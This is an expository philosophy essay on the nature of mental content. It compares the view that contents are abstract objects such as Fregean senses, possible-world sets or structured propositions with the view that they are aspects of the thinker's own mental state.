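# Whether mental content is a concrete neural state or an abstract object

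## Content, the state that carries it, and the thing it is about

Mental content is what a thought, wish or experience presents or represents. Believing that the earth orbits the sun, seeing a bottle on a table and daydreaming about a concert are all mental states with content. Such states are of or about something, a feature philosophers call intentionality (the word has no special connection with doing things on purpose). Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what kind of thing a content is. Some take contents to be abstract objects, like numbers. Others take them to be aspects of the thinker's mind. Still others hold that only the thinker's concrete state is real, and that its "content" is an abstract label people use to keep track of it.

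"Content" can be defined without assuming any of these views. Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Intentionality a Relation?* (2023), a dialogue between characters who defend rival theories, defines content as what a mental state represents. On that definition, a content could be an ordinary thing, an abstract thing or a feature of a mind.

### An empty fridge

Suppose Nadia believes that there is beer in the fridge, but her flatmate drank it all last night. Her belief has a vehicle, a content and an attitude, and would normally have an object too. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the belief, presumably some pattern of connections or firing in her brain. (In an artificial neural network, it would be a vector of activations, the list of numbers that the network's units take on at a given step.) The content is what she believes, that there is beer in the fridge. The object is what the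 belief is about, and here part of it is missing, because the fridge exists but the beer does not. The attitude is the stance she takes toward the content, which here is belief but could also be hope or dread. *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example in which one person believes that Elvis is dead, another fears it and a third regrets it, all with the same content.

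The content of a belief, the state that carries it, and the thing it is about can vary independently. If the flatmate puts a bottle of beer in the fridge while Nadia is at work, her belief gains an object and becomes true, although nothing in her head has changed and she still believes the same thing. Her brother may share that belief even if his brain differs from hers cell by cell. Nadia might also think of one bottle both as the beer in the fridge and as whatever is making that rattling noise, without realising they are the same thing.

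A simpler theory would drop the content and keep only the object. Thinking about beer would then just be a relation between Nadia and some beer. Bourget and Mendelovici call this the Naive View, and it fits the way people talk. But it has trouble with the empty fridge, where there is no beer for Nadia to be related to. A defender can reply that a belief with no object has no content either, but then Nadia's mind would be blank, and it plainly isn't. The defender also couldn't distinguish between states that have no object, such as hallucinating a full bottle and hallucinating an octopus wrapped around one's arm.

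A more careful defender says that the content is the beer when there is beer, and something else when there is none. One of Bourget and Mendelovici's characters objects that this is ad hoc, since the two states seem alike to the person who has them and lead to the same inferences and behaviour. This objection doesn't refute the view, because a philosopher can accept the split in order to keep real beer as the content of successful thoughts. But the view concedes that at least some contents are not the things they seem to be about, and it leaves open what those contents are.

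The content of a desire is different from what would satisfy it. If Nadia wants a beer, only a real beer would satisfy her. But while she has none, there is no concrete fact of her having one, so no such fact can be the content of her desire. It sounds absurd to say that she wants an abstract or mental entity because people confuse the content of her desire with what would satisfy it.

### Abstract and concrete

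Almost everyone agrees that a fridge is concrete and the number seven is abstract, but there is no agreed account of what separates concrete objects from abstract ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), the closest thing to a standard definition is that an abstract object has no location in space and no causal power. Some things meet one of these conditions but not the other.

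Having a location and having effects may not go together. Some philosophers hold that the set whose only member is Plato is located wherever Plato is, yet the set has no effects of its own, because any effects are Plato's. Kafka's story *The Metamorphosis* has no location, though its printed copies do, but the story seems to affect its readers. Chess came to Persia from India in the seventh century and has changed since, as things in space and time do, yet it makes no sense to ask how much space chess takes up. Some philosophers also believe that the brain produces conscious states that have no effects, and hardly anyone would class these states with abstract objects such as numbers.

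Here, a thing is concrete if it has a location in space and time and can cause or be caused, and abstract if it has no such location. The usual view is that abstract things also lack causal power, but someone who thinks that contents are abstract may want to contest this. The definition leaves it out because it should not settle the dispute over content in advance. Plato, for example, thought of his Forms, the ancestors of today's abstract objects, as causes above all else.

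The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case very close to the problem of content. John is thinking about the Pythagorean theorem, someone asks what is on his mind, and he answers. His thinking caused his answer, and it consisted in his standing in some relation to the theorem, much as a rock's hitting a window consists in the rock's coming into a relation to the glass. Yet people say that the rock broke the window, but not that the theorem moved John's lips. Few philosophers have worked on the open problem of what this difference is.

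### Properties, propositions, types

A property is a way a thing can be, such as cold, fragile, or worth two euros. A cold bottle instantiates coldness, meaning it has that property, and a property that nothing has is uninstantiated. Philosophers who believe in universals, which are properties understood as general items, disagree over whether universals need instances. Platonic universals exist whether or not anything has them, while Aristotelian universals exist only in the things that have them. Platonic universals are therefore abstract by the test of location. Aristotelian universals are located where their instances are, if anywhere, so they are not clearly abstract or concrete.

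Nothing today has the property of being a beer in Nadia's fridge. An Aristotelian can still explain how people represent that property, because there are beers elsewhere, and fridges, and things inside other things, and a mind could combine these to form the missing property. This explanation would not work for any property that people represent but that nothing has and that has no simpler parts to combine. Bourget and Mendelovici's candidate is redness, understood as the quality that a ripe tomato appears to have and that, some philosophers argue, no surface really has.

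A proposition is what someone believes or states, and it can be true or false. Nadia's belief, her brother's, and a note on the kitchen table reading "Es ist Bier im Kühlschrank" all express the same false proposition. Propositions are the usual candidates for the contents of beliefs. A mental picture of a bottle also has content, but it is less clear that this content can be true or false.

A type is a kind, and a token is a particular dated instance of it. The word "beer" has four letter tokens but three letter types, because E occurs twice. Nadia's belief and her brother's are likewise two tokens of one type, one in her head and one in his. This makes talk of sharing ambiguous. Two sisters who wear the same coat may take turns with one coat, or each may own a coat of the same make. Similarly, two people who believe the same thing may both be related to one item, or each may have her own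 item, similar to the other's.

### The puzzle

With these terms in place, the difficulty about content comes down to three claims:

1. Contents can be shared, can be true or false, and can concern what does not exist.
2. Contents make a difference, here and now, to what a thinker does.
3. Nothing concrete can be shared, true or false, and about the non-existent in the way that contents are, and nothing abstract can make a difference to what anyone does.

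If every content is either concrete or abstract, at least one of the three claims is false. Yet there is some reason to believe each. Nadia and her brother agree about the beer, and the flatmate who disagrees contradicts them both, which suggests that there is one thing the siblings accept and the flatmate rejects. Content also seems to make a difference to what people do. Nadia gets up and goes to the kitchen, but she would have stayed on the sofa if she had believed that there was only milk in the fridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representation, philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske stress that people's beliefs and desires reliably indicate what they will do, and that there is little else to go on in making sense of people.

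The third claim is the one that most theories challenge, and it is less secure than it looks. Its first half rests on the thought that an episode in Nadia's brain belongs to her alone and happens in one place, and that a patch of tissue, like a kidney, cannot be true or false. But perhaps agreement requires only two tokens of one type. The ink on the kitchen note is also concrete, yet people call the note false, if only because of what it says. The second half relies on a picture of causes as things that push. Something with no location cannot push a neuron, but as John and his theorem show, it is a further question whether it can still matter to what the neuron does.

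The roles we assign to content may also be played by different things. Bourget and Mendelovici distinguish a cognitive role from an alethic one (from the Greek for truth). The cognitive role is played by what a person has in mind, reasons with and acts on, and the alethic role by what sets the conditions for the thought to be true. Bourget and Mendelovici treat the cognitive role as part of what "content" means and leave open whether the same item plays the alethic role. If different items play the two roles, something concrete could send Nadia to the kitchen while something abstract determines whether she is right about the fridge, and the puzzle would come from using one word for both.

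### What a content is, what carries it, what fixes it

Debates about content often conflate three questions. The first is what a content is, whether an abstract object, an aspect of a mind, or a mere label. The second is what carries it, which is partly a question for neuroscience. The third is what fixes it, or what makes a given state of Nadia's brain a belief about beer rather than about milk or nothing at all. A theory of content is an answer to the third question. The usual proposals appeal to what causes the state, to a function it has acquired, or to a match in structure between brain states and what they represent.

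Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. A scientist who found the cells whose activity carries Nadia's belief would have found a vehicle, and all sides could accept that. Those who think contents are abstract hold that the brain state stands in some relation to an abstract content, and they can add that this relation consists in causal links or biological functions. The simple choice between a neural state and an abstract object is therefore partly a false one, because a neural state may carry the content on every view. The dispute is over whether the content is anything beyond that state.

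An argument that Stephen Stich published in 1983 shows why it pays to keep the questions apart. Stich held that a scientific psychology should not classify mental states by their contents at all. What a state can cause depends on its own internal structure, he argued, whereas its content depends on matters outside it, such as its history and the thinker's surroundings. This is a direct threat to the idea that contents make a difference to what people do. But the threat has nothing to do with contents being abstract. It comes from what fixes them, and it would remain if contents were as concrete as bricks. (Stich later changed his mind on several of these points.)

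### From Brentano to Frege

The current debate descends from Franz Brentano, who in 1874 tried to distinguish psychology from physics by the "intentional inexistence" of an object in every mental act. Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality* that "inexistence" means existing *in* something, not failing to exist. Brentano's claim was that the object of a thought is contained in the act of thinking it. He drew no line between content and object, and his theory had no propositions. On his account, to judge that it is raining is to acknowledge rain, and Nadia affirms beer. The empty fridge posed no special problem for him, because he thought that science studies only appearances, which depend on minds. Crane points out in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence* that this made Paris as much an appearance as anything else. By 1911 Brentano thought that the objects of thought are things,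 which may or may not exist. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but a thinker can exist without the thing she thinks of. He concluded that thinking is perhaps only "quasi-relational", which Crane considers little more than a statement of the problem.

In 1894 Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski drew the distinction that his teacher lacked. His problem was how to explain true judgements such as that the aether, once thought to fill all space, does not exist. If the thing being rejected is in the mind, it exists and the judgement is false. If it is outside the mind, there seems to be nothing to reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, he answered that the act of thinking has a content, which is in the mind and exists, and an object, the aether, which does not. He compared content and object to the two meanings of "a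 painted landscape", which can be the canvas or the hillside. Thoughts with different contents can also have the same object, as when one person thinks of the Roman town of Juvavum and another of Mozart's birthplace, and both are thinking of Salzburg. Bernard Bolzano had drawn the distinction in 1837, but Twardowski, unlike Bolzano, took a content to be something mental that lasts only as long as the act. Twardowski also insisted that every such act has an object, even a thought of a round square. He would have said that Nadia's belief has an object that happens not to exist, a view that appeals mainly to people who already think every name refers to something.

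Twardowski's contents were still private, one to each thinker, and Gottlob Frege had already argued against treating numbers that way. If numbers were ideas in the mind, Frege argued in 1884, your 17 would be different from mine, and arithmetic would have no common subject. In 1918 he argued that thoughts, by which he meant what sentences express, are not ideas either. If the thought that there is beer in the fridge were an idea in Nadia's mind, her flatmate could not deny it, because the flatmate could deny only her own ideas. Frege concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", outside both the physical world and anyone's consciousness.

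## The view that content is an abstract object

Most philosophers who posit a third realm of abstract contents do so because the ordinary world contains too few things and facts to serve as the contents of everyone's thoughts. Their case begins with the shortcomings of the Naive View, on which thinking about something is just standing in a relation to that thing, or to a fact about it.

### The inventory problem

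Introspection gives the Naive View some support. When Nadia thinks about her brother, he himself seems to be what she has in mind. Bourget and Mendelovici reply that a child who thinks about Santa Claus has the same impression, even though Santa doesn't exist. Since the impression would arise whether or not the person existed, it is poor evidence that the person is part of the thought.

That reply only removes a reason for holding the view. The inventory problem, as Bourget and Mendelovici call it, is an argument against the view. The world does not contain enough ordinary objects and facts to serve as the contents of all the thoughts people have. For example, there is no beer in Nadia's fridge, and there is no Santa or Pegasus. Appealing to facts instead of objects doesn't help, because no fact corresponds to a false belief.

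Even when the objects of thought exist, there can be too few of them to account for the differences between beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses the case of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent. It is natural to say that she doesn't believe Clark can fly. If so, she has one belief and lacks the other, though both would be about the same man. Indefinite thoughts raise a further difficulty. Someone may want to meet a Justin Bieber fan without having any particular fan in mind, yet every fan who exists is a particular one. Roderick Chisholm described the linguistic counterparts of these difficulties in 1957, and the difficulties are still the traditional objections to the Naive View.

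Kriegel, in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, accounts for thoughts about things that don't exist by denying that representing is a relation. Believers in abstract contents keep the relation but say it connects the thinker to an abstract object.

### What abstract contents would explain

On the abstract view, a content exists independently of anything that happens in space and time, including whether anyone ever thinks it. A child's thought about Santa is then a relation to something that exists, perhaps a proposition or a cluster of properties such as being jolly and coming down chimneys. The cluster exists even though nobody has all the properties in it. If nothing has one of the simple properties either, the view requires properties that exist without instances. Bourget and Mendelovici consider this view to have been dominant since at least Bertrand Russell's 1912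 work and Frege's 1918 essay.

Frege used abstract contents to explain disagreement in his argument about ideas. They also help to explain logic. Suppose Nadia believes that the beer is in the fridge or the cellar, and her brother believes that it is not in the cellar. It follows from their beliefs that the beer is in the fridge, although neither has drawn that conclusion and perhaps no one ever will. It is hard to see how an event in her brain and an event in his could have that consequence simply as events. A defender of abstract contents can say that one content follows from two others, and that each sibling's brain matters only because it connects the sibling to one of them. A similar point applies to truth. There were rocks before there were minds, and presumably it was true then that there were rocks. Similar thoughts in two people might be enough to explain why they agree, but are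 less help in explaining truths and consequences that nobody has thought of.

In *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality*, Bourget adds an argument from conscious experience. Someone who tries to describe the experience of looking at a red ball ends up using words that mean *a red ball*. These words stand for properties of balls and tomatoes, not of minds, yet they describe the experience itself and not merely its usual cause. Bourget infers that the properties are constituents of the experience. The ball itself need not be a constituent, since the experience could be just the same with no ball there. He compares this to "I ordered a red ball", which can be true when there is no particular ball that the speaker ordered.

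He also appeals to people's inference that anyone who experiences a red ball experiences something, even in a hallucination, when that something can't be a ball. Mendelovici replies that people would talk this way even if experience involved no relation, because it saves effort to reuse the words they already have for things around them. Bourget answers that this presupposes an ability to think about those things, which he thinks her own theory fails to explain. Still, grammar is weak evidence about what exists, since people talk about doing things for each other's sake without believing that sakes exist.

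### Frege's senses

None of this settles what sort of abstract object a content is. Soames (2023) says in *What we know about numbers and propositions and how we know it* that everybody knows a good deal about propositions, such as that people believe and assert them and that they are true or false, but that philosophers still don't know what they are. Crawford (2005) surveys three models in *Propositions*: structures of senses, sets of possible worlds, and structures of objects and properties.

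Frege proposed that each expression has a sense, which differs both from the thing the expression stands for and from any feelings a speaker attaches to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) says it may help to think of a sense as a descriptive condition that just one thing meets. The sense of "Superman" might be something like *the caped hero who protects the city*, and the sense of "Clark Kent" *the shy reporter at the next desk*. One man meets both conditions. A whole sentence also expresses a sense, which Frege called a thought, and he seems to have held that its parts are the senses of the sentence's words. Lois's belief about Superman and the belief she lacks about Clark therefore have different contents. The proposal also accounts for beliefs about Santa, because a condition can exist even if nobody meets it.

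Senses do not automatically combine into a thought. Frege pointed out that the senses of "the number 2" and "the concept prime number" need a link. The words "falls under" supply it because their sense is incomplete, or "unsaturated", with a gap on either side for the other two senses to fill. This image is vivid, but it does not explain how a sense can have gaps. Frege knew how little he could show his readers. In the 1918 essay, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* quotes, he envied the mineralogist who can pass round a crystal, because "I cannot put a thought in the hands of my readers."

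### Four worlds

The possible-worlds model is much easier to state exactly. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Logicians developed the idea in the late 1950s and 1960s to interpret claims about necessity and possibility, and some of them also used it to define a proposition as the set of all worlds at which it is true.

Suppose that there are only two facts to settle, whether it is raining and whether it is cold. That makes four worlds:

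| World | Raining? | Cold? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

The proposition that it is raining is the set {w1, w2}, and the proposition that it is cold is {w1, w3}. Logical words correspond to operations on sets. "It is raining and cold" expresses the set of worlds in both, {w1}. "It is raining or cold" expresses the set of worlds in either, {w1, w2, w3}, and "it is not raining" expresses the set of worlds outside {w1, w2}, which is {w3, w4}. If the actual world is w2, where it is raining but not cold, the proposition that it is raining is true because w2 belongs to it, and the proposition that it is cold is false because w2 does not.

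A proposition P entails a proposition Q when every world in P is also in Q (P ⊆ Q). The proposition that it is raining and cold entails the proposition that it is raining, since {w1} ⊆ {w1, w2}. The proposition that it is raining does not entail the proposition that it is cold, since w2 is in {w1, w2} but not in {w1, w3}. Two propositions are incompatible when no world is in both. A proposition that contains fewer worlds is more informative because it rules out more of them.

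If contents are sets of possible worlds, all necessary truths have the same content. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true at all four worlds, so it expresses {w1, w2, w3, w4}. "It is cold or it is not cold" expresses the same set, though one sentence is about rain and the other about temperature. This happens however many worlds there are, because a necessary truth is true at all of them. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has the same content as 1 + 1 = 2. If belief is a relation to a content, anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number, and a mathematician who proves a theorem after ten years' work has believed it since she learned that 1 + 1 = 2. The problem also affects contingent sentences. "It is raining, and it is either cold or not cold" expresses {w1, w2}, as "it is raining" does.

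One possible repair is to add impossible worlds, such as one where George Bush is Ronald Reagan, or incomplete worlds, where some matters are unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Scott Soames argued against such repairs in the 1980s. He held that, given some other plausible assumptions, sentences with different structures and different subject matter can still have the same content. Many regard his argument as devastating.

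### A mountain in a proposition

Soames concluded that a proposition must have parts, which correspond roughly to the meanings of the words in a sentence that expresses it. In the notation that he and Nathan Salmon use, "Scott runs" expresses ⟨⟨Scott⟩, running⟩. The brackets mark an ordered list, with the man himself in one place and the property of running in the other. The negation of this proposition is ⟨NOT, ⟨⟨Scott⟩, running⟩⟩.

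If contents are structured, the two truisms about the weather are different contents, because one has raining among its parts and the other has being cold. Both are still true at every world, so contents that are true at all the same worlds can differ, much as 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 are different sums with the same result. One can still test for entailment by working out from each structure the set of worlds at which it is true, then checking whether one set is a subset of the other.

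Russell had proposed structured propositions in 1903, and he and Frege disagreed about what they contain. Frege wrote to him that the thought that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high contains only the sense of the mountain's name, not the mountain "with all its snowfields". Russell answered that the mountain itself is a part. Saul Kripke gave Russell's answer some support in the early 1970s, when he argued that whether "Aristotle was a great philosopher" would have been true in other circumstances depends on what Aristotle himself would have been like in them.

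But a proposition that contains a mountain is an odd sort of abstract object, and it brings back the difficulties of the Naive View. Superman and Clark are the same man, so the proposition that Superman can fly would be the proposition that Clark can fly. Salmon and Soames accept such results, which many philosophers find incredible. And since Santa does not exist, the thought that Santa is jolly would lack one of its parts.

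Bourget avoids both problems by leaving particular objects out of contents. On his account, the contents of experience are possible states of affairs composed only of properties and logical operations such as "there is". He prefers these to sets of worlds because people who attend to an experience might reasonably claim to find redness and roundness there, but nobody finds a set of worlds. In his dialogue with Mendelovici, the defender of abstract contents treats thoughts about individuals the same way. To think that Justin Bieber is a pop star is to think that someone with certain features is a pop star, and the thought is about Bieber because he fits those features well enough. Kripke attacked theories of this kind, and most philosophers now reject them, so the version of the view that best explains thoughts about Santa has the most difficulty explaining thoughts about real people.

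Structures also raise Frege's question of what holds the parts together. Jason, Patti and loving are the parts of both the proposition that Jason loves Patti and the proposition that Patti loves Jason. In 1903 Russell, one of the founders of the view that content is abstract, seems to have thought that the relation binds the parts by actually relating them. But if loving actually relates Jason to Patti, then Jason loves Patti, so it seems there could be no false propositions. Bourget notes that by 1912, doubts about false propositions had led Russell to give up mind-independent propositions. He kept their abstract parts, suggesting that a person who seems to be aware of a single proposition is really related to several universals at once.

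### Which set, and which structure?

Why should the proposition that Scott runs be ⟨⟨Scott⟩, running⟩ rather than ⟨running, ⟨Scott⟩⟩, which has the same parts and would serve just as well? Paul Benacerraf raised the same question about numbers in 1965. Mathematicians can construct the natural numbers out of sets in more than one way. If zero is the empty set ∅ and one is {∅}, then two is {∅, {∅}} by John von Neumann's method but {{∅}} by Ernst Zermelo's. Arithmetic works equally well either way, even though two has two members by von Neumann's method and only one by Zermelo's. There seems to be no reason to think either set *is* the number two.

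Palmira argues in *Arbitrary reference, numbers, and propositions* that this problem of arbitrary identification arises for propositions whenever two candidates fill the roles of a proposition equally well. These roles include being the meaning of sentences, the object of beliefs and the bearer of truth. In the four-world example, the proposition that it is raining could be the set {w1, w2} or the function that assigns "true" to w1 and w2 and "false" to w3 and w4. The set determines the function and vice versa, but they are different things. David Lewis denied that any single object of this sort could fill all the roles. Palmira replies that the problem remains, because a set and a function can fill even some of the roles equally well.

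In *Propositions, numbers, and the problem of arbitrary identification*, Moore (1999) accepts the argument and concludes that propositions are a basic kind of thing. Trenton Merricks holds a view of this sort, on which propositions are abstract, have no parts, and represent the world as being a certain way. On his view, nothing explains how they do this. Treating propositions as basic disposes of the objection, because if they aren't sets, it doesn't matter that nobody can say which sets they are. But it also gives up on explaining propositions in terms of something better understood, which was much of the attraction of the other models.

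Palmira would rather keep the reduction. On this proposal, "the proposition that it is raining" refers arbitrarily to exactly one of the candidates, so nobody can know which. There can be a right answer even if nobody knows it. But if nothing in the way people use the phrase favours one candidate, it is unclear what could single it out. Some defenders of arbitrary reference treat this as a basic fact that has no explanation, which Palmira considers a drawback. Others imagine ideal agents who simply choose one.

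Jeffrey King, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also objects to treating propositions as ordered lists. The list ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ is neither true nor false, so it is unclear why a list containing Scott and running should be either. King identifies the proposition that Dara swims with the fact, roughly, that some language has a sentence whose parts stand for Dara and for swimming. The proposition can be true or false because speakers interpret the arrangement of those parts as ascribing swimming to her. This explains why propositions can be true or false, but such propositions would not exist without sentences, so the abstract view would lose its claim that there were truths before there were minds.

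Crawford notes that it is often unclear whether theories of propositions are about the nature of propositions. Perhaps sets of worlds only model contents, as a map models a coastline, in which case nobody needs to choose between equally good models. But Bourget points out that a set which merely models an experience's truth conditions cannot explain why the experience has them. The arbitrariness objection is a good reason not to identify contents with sets or lists, but it gives no reason to deny that contents are abstract.

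### Getting hold of a content

An account of contents has to explain how people can think them. Bourget and Mendelovici raise this problem first against the Naive View, which must explain how a relation to a bottle in another room could bring the bottle to Nadia's mind. Being within two metres of the bottle, or taller than it, would not do so. Abstract contents face the same problem. Their lack of location seems to help, because they aren't in another room, but they aren't where Nadia is either, and we still need to explain how she can think them.

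Frege said little about how people grasp thoughts. He thought it enough that they do, and he sometimes set the question aside as a matter for psychology. In *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, Burge finds a similar gap in Frege's main project. Frege wanted his account of the foundations of arithmetic to reveal the nature of arithmetical knowledge, but he wrote very little about how anyone knows those foundations.

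Bourget points out that concrete things stand in relations to abstract objects just by being the way they are. A bag of sugar with a mass of two kilograms is related to the number two without having any contact with it, even though the number is outside space and time. Facts about Nadia's brain might likewise determine which content she has. But the sugar does not think, so the comparison does not explain grasping.

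The defender in the dialogue offers a closer comparison with the Platonic account of properties, on which a tomato is round because it stands in a special relation, instantiation, to the abstract universal roundness. If a relation to something abstract can make a tomato round, perhaps representing is a second such relation, which makes a mind the way it is. A critic can doubt that instantiation is a relation at all. If it were, a further relation would have to link it to the tomato and roundness, another would have to link that relation to the rest, and so on without end. Even a Platonist might hesitate to accept a second relation of this kind, introduced only because a theory of content needs it.

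Bourget admits that the relation is mysterious, but replies that the way consciousness arises is already as mysterious as anything could be, and that the abstract view does not claim to explain it. That is a fair reply for conscious experience, which is his subject, but it is less persuasive for ordinary beliefs. Nadia still believes that there is beer in the fridge when she is fast asleep. She has no conscious experience of the fridge then, so the mystery of consciousness does not explain why her relation to that content is mysterious.

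### Wanting a beer

One objection is that Nadia wants a beer and has no interest in abstractions. Part of the reply is that the content of a desire is different from what would satisfy it. The defender in Bourget and Mendelovici adds that what Nadia wants, strictly, is *that she has a beer*. The content of her desire is a proposition, but she doesn't desire a proposition, just as someone who fears that it will rain isn't afraid of a proposition. If she insists that the beer be concrete, the defender can say that the content of her desire is *that she has a concrete beer*.

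Nadia may answer that a proposition about a concrete beer is still not concrete. The defender then says that once she has her beer, the proposition obtains, and a proposition that obtains is a fact, which is concrete. Mendelovici objects elsewhere that this confuses a concrete state of the world with an abstract object. Bourget replies that obtaining is not part of the nature of a state of affairs. Zebras do not eat aluminium, but they might have, and then that same state of affairs would have been a fact. If he is right, however, the same thing can be abstract before Nadia has her beer and concrete afterwards, which is hard to square with defining abstract objects as things without a location. Bourget has a safer alternative that is enough to answer Nadia. On this view, facts and possible states of affairs are different kinds of thing, and a state of affairs obtains when something in the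 world has the properties in it.

A related objection from Kriegel is that when people think of dragons, they seem to be aware of large concrete animals, not abstractions. Bourget replies that the properties in the content can include being in a certain place at a certain time. He adds that people who introspect on a visual experience find nothing in it that could not recur. If someone swapped the bottle in front of Nadia for an identical one, she could not tell the difference by looking, which suggests that no particular bottle is part of the content. But this shows at most that the content is general, and Aristotelian universals are general without being clearly abstract.

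Bourget and Mendelovici disagree even about how the reply to Nadia works. Mendelovici thinks it depends on a distinction between how a content appears and what it really is. Bourget thinks it needs no such distinction, and he doubts that one can separate what a content is from what the mental state represents. If Mendelovici is right, a content that appears to be a beer on the table could really be either abstract or mental.

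## The view that content is part of the thinker's mind

The Naive View and the abstract view both make thinking a relation to something that exists whether or not anyone thinks about it, so both have to explain how a thinker grasps that thing. On the third view in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, which they call the Aspect View, content is an aspect of the thinker's own mental state. When Nadia believes that there is beer in the fridge, the content of her belief is an aspect of her mental state, so she has no separate thing to grasp. An aspect may be a part that could not exist without the state, a property of the state, or even the whole state. Similarly, the waltz a couple dance is the way they are dancing, not a third thing in addition to them.

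This view does not have to posit objects for people to think about. A child can think of Santa just by having the thought, and an experience can be of red just by having a reddish character, even if nothing in the world is red in that sense. The view also places contents in the mind, where they can affect what a person does.

### Four versions

Defenders of the view disagree about which aspect of a state is its content. In *Intentional psychologism*, Pitt (2008) claims that conscious thoughts have a phenomenal character different from that of images or sensations. People can tell by introspection, without inference, which thought they are having, and Pitt argues that they could not do this unless each thought had a distinctive character. He once believed that this character determines which abstract proposition a thought expresses, but he now believes that it is the content. He argues that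 a thought is the thought that there is beer in the fridge because of what it is like to think it, just as a pain is a pain because of how it feels and not because it represents pain. Strictly, the content is the type of phenomenal character, and Nadia's thought is one token of it.

Kriegel treats representing as something a mind does, and identifies contents with ways of doing it. In *Attenuated Representationalism*, Mendelovici (2022) describes contents as properties or dependent parts of mental states. In the dialogue, the character who defends the Aspect View takes contents to be phenomenal characters, and each thinker has her own. Laura Gow also denies that experience is a relation, but unlike the other three, she does not identify having content with being conscious.

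The versions that do identify them have trouble with beliefs that people keep while asleep, such as Nadia's about the beer. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Mendelovici treats conscious content as basic and derives other kinds of content from people's dispositions to ascribe contents to themselves. The sleeping Nadia would then believe that there is beer in the fridge partly because of what she is disposed to ascribe to herself. This answer is workable, but it means that most of the beliefs people hold at any given moment have only derived content.

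### From the mind to the brain

None of these versions places content in the brain, so someone who thinks that minds are immaterial could accept any of them. To conclude that content is a neural state, one has to add that mental states are brain states. That premise is enough if the content is the whole state or a part of it. But some philosophers believe that brain states have phenomenal properties that are not physical. So if the content is a property of the state, one also has to assume that phenomenal characters are physical properties, which Pitt leaves open.

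Even if both assumptions hold, vehicle and content would remain distinct on most versions of the view. The content of Nadia's belief would be one feature of the firing pattern that carries it, as pitch is one feature of a note. The pattern also has many properties that are not part of what she believes, such as its location and energy use.

### Words in the head

Many cognitive scientists say that concepts are in the head, but they usually mean something weaker than this view. In *The Ontology of Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2007) compare two accounts. On one, a concept is a mental representation, much like a word in an inner language, and beliefs are made up of such representations. On the other, a concept is an abstract object, one of the senses that make up a Fregean proposition.

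Inner words would explain how a finite brain can think so many different thoughts. Margolis and Laurence use the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can understand 10²⁰ twenty-word sentences, given an average of ten choices for each word. The brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, and the universe is only about 10¹⁷ seconds old. A brain could not store so many thoughts ready-made, but it could produce them from a small stock of inner words and rules for combining them. Inner words would also have both physical properties and meanings, so a brain could work as a computer does, going through physical steps that make sense as reasoning.

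Margolis and Laurence think that the usual arguments for abstract senses fail. Frege's complaint that ideas are private confuses tokens with types, since two people could have different tokens of the same inner word. Frege also objected that nobody can check whether two people's ideas match, since no one can have both in a single consciousness. Margolis and Laurence reply that communication requires people to mean the same thing, not to be certain that they do. Georges Rey pointed out that the same image of Paris could serve in a thought about Paris or in a thought about France. But we can classify images by what they are about as well as by how they look, just as we can count "bank" as two words with the same spelling.

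One could also combine the two accounts by saying that concepts are inner words classified by the senses they express. Margolis and Laurence find this consistent but reject it, because they doubt that senses can explain what they were meant to explain, which is how people can think of one thing in two ways without realising it. Senses are outside the mind, just as mountains are, so it should be possible to think of one sense in two ways too, just as people think of the number two both as the only even prime and as one plus one. Margolis and Laurence add that nobody has explained how people grasp senses.

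Their alternative is to explain the differences by properties of the inner words. Suppose Bob hears about a political writer called Noam Chomsky, and later about a linguist of the same name, and thinks they are different men. He now has two inner words, which lead him to different conclusions. He then forgets everything except that each man is a famous writer. The two words now play the same role in his reasoning, yet he still believes that there are two Chomskys, so something like a difference in spelling must keep the words apart. But it is unclear how to compare inner spellings between people. If Anne has only one concept of Chomsky, there may be no fact about which of Bob's two it matches. Margolis and Laurence accept this, since it isn't obvious that there is a match to find.

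These are arguments against abstract senses, but they do not establish the Aspect View. Margolis and Laurence's theory is about the vehicles of content. They claim that inner words have meanings, not that they are meanings. Someone could agree with them and still hold that the content of the inner word for beer is beer itself, or the abstract property of being beer. Sacchi (2022), in *Is Psychologism Unavoidable in a Phenomenologically Adequate Account of Mental Content?*, similarly distinguishes Jerry Fodor, who puts representations in the mind but leaves their contents outside, from Pitt, who puts both in the mind.

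### How two people disagree

Frege's complaint that nobody could deny anyone else's ideas is harder to answer if contents are in the mind. The defender of this view in Bourget and Mendelovici accepts that people's contents are, strictly speaking, private. But two people can have contents of the same or similar types, and the defender thinks this is enough for disagreement. Nadia's flatmate disagrees with her by rejecting a content of the same type as the one she accepts.

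Sacchi agrees that people *can* share types, but doubts that they often do. She imagines a botanist and a layman both thinking about a pohutukawa, a kind of tree. What it is like to think about the tree presumably differs between them. On Pitt's theory, thoughts that differ in this way have different contents, so the two rarely think the same thing about pohutukawas. Similar differences in expertise are common. Pitt could reply that only a core of a thought's phenomenal character determines its content. For the concept of a cat, the core might include something mammal-like and something feline. But Sacchi sees no principled way to include these and leave out the tail and the soft fur.

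This is a serious difficulty for Pitt. It matters less to Mendelovici, who can settle for similar types. But contradiction, unlike similarity, doesn't come in degrees. If the flatmate rejects something that is only similar to what Nadia accepts, they might both be right.

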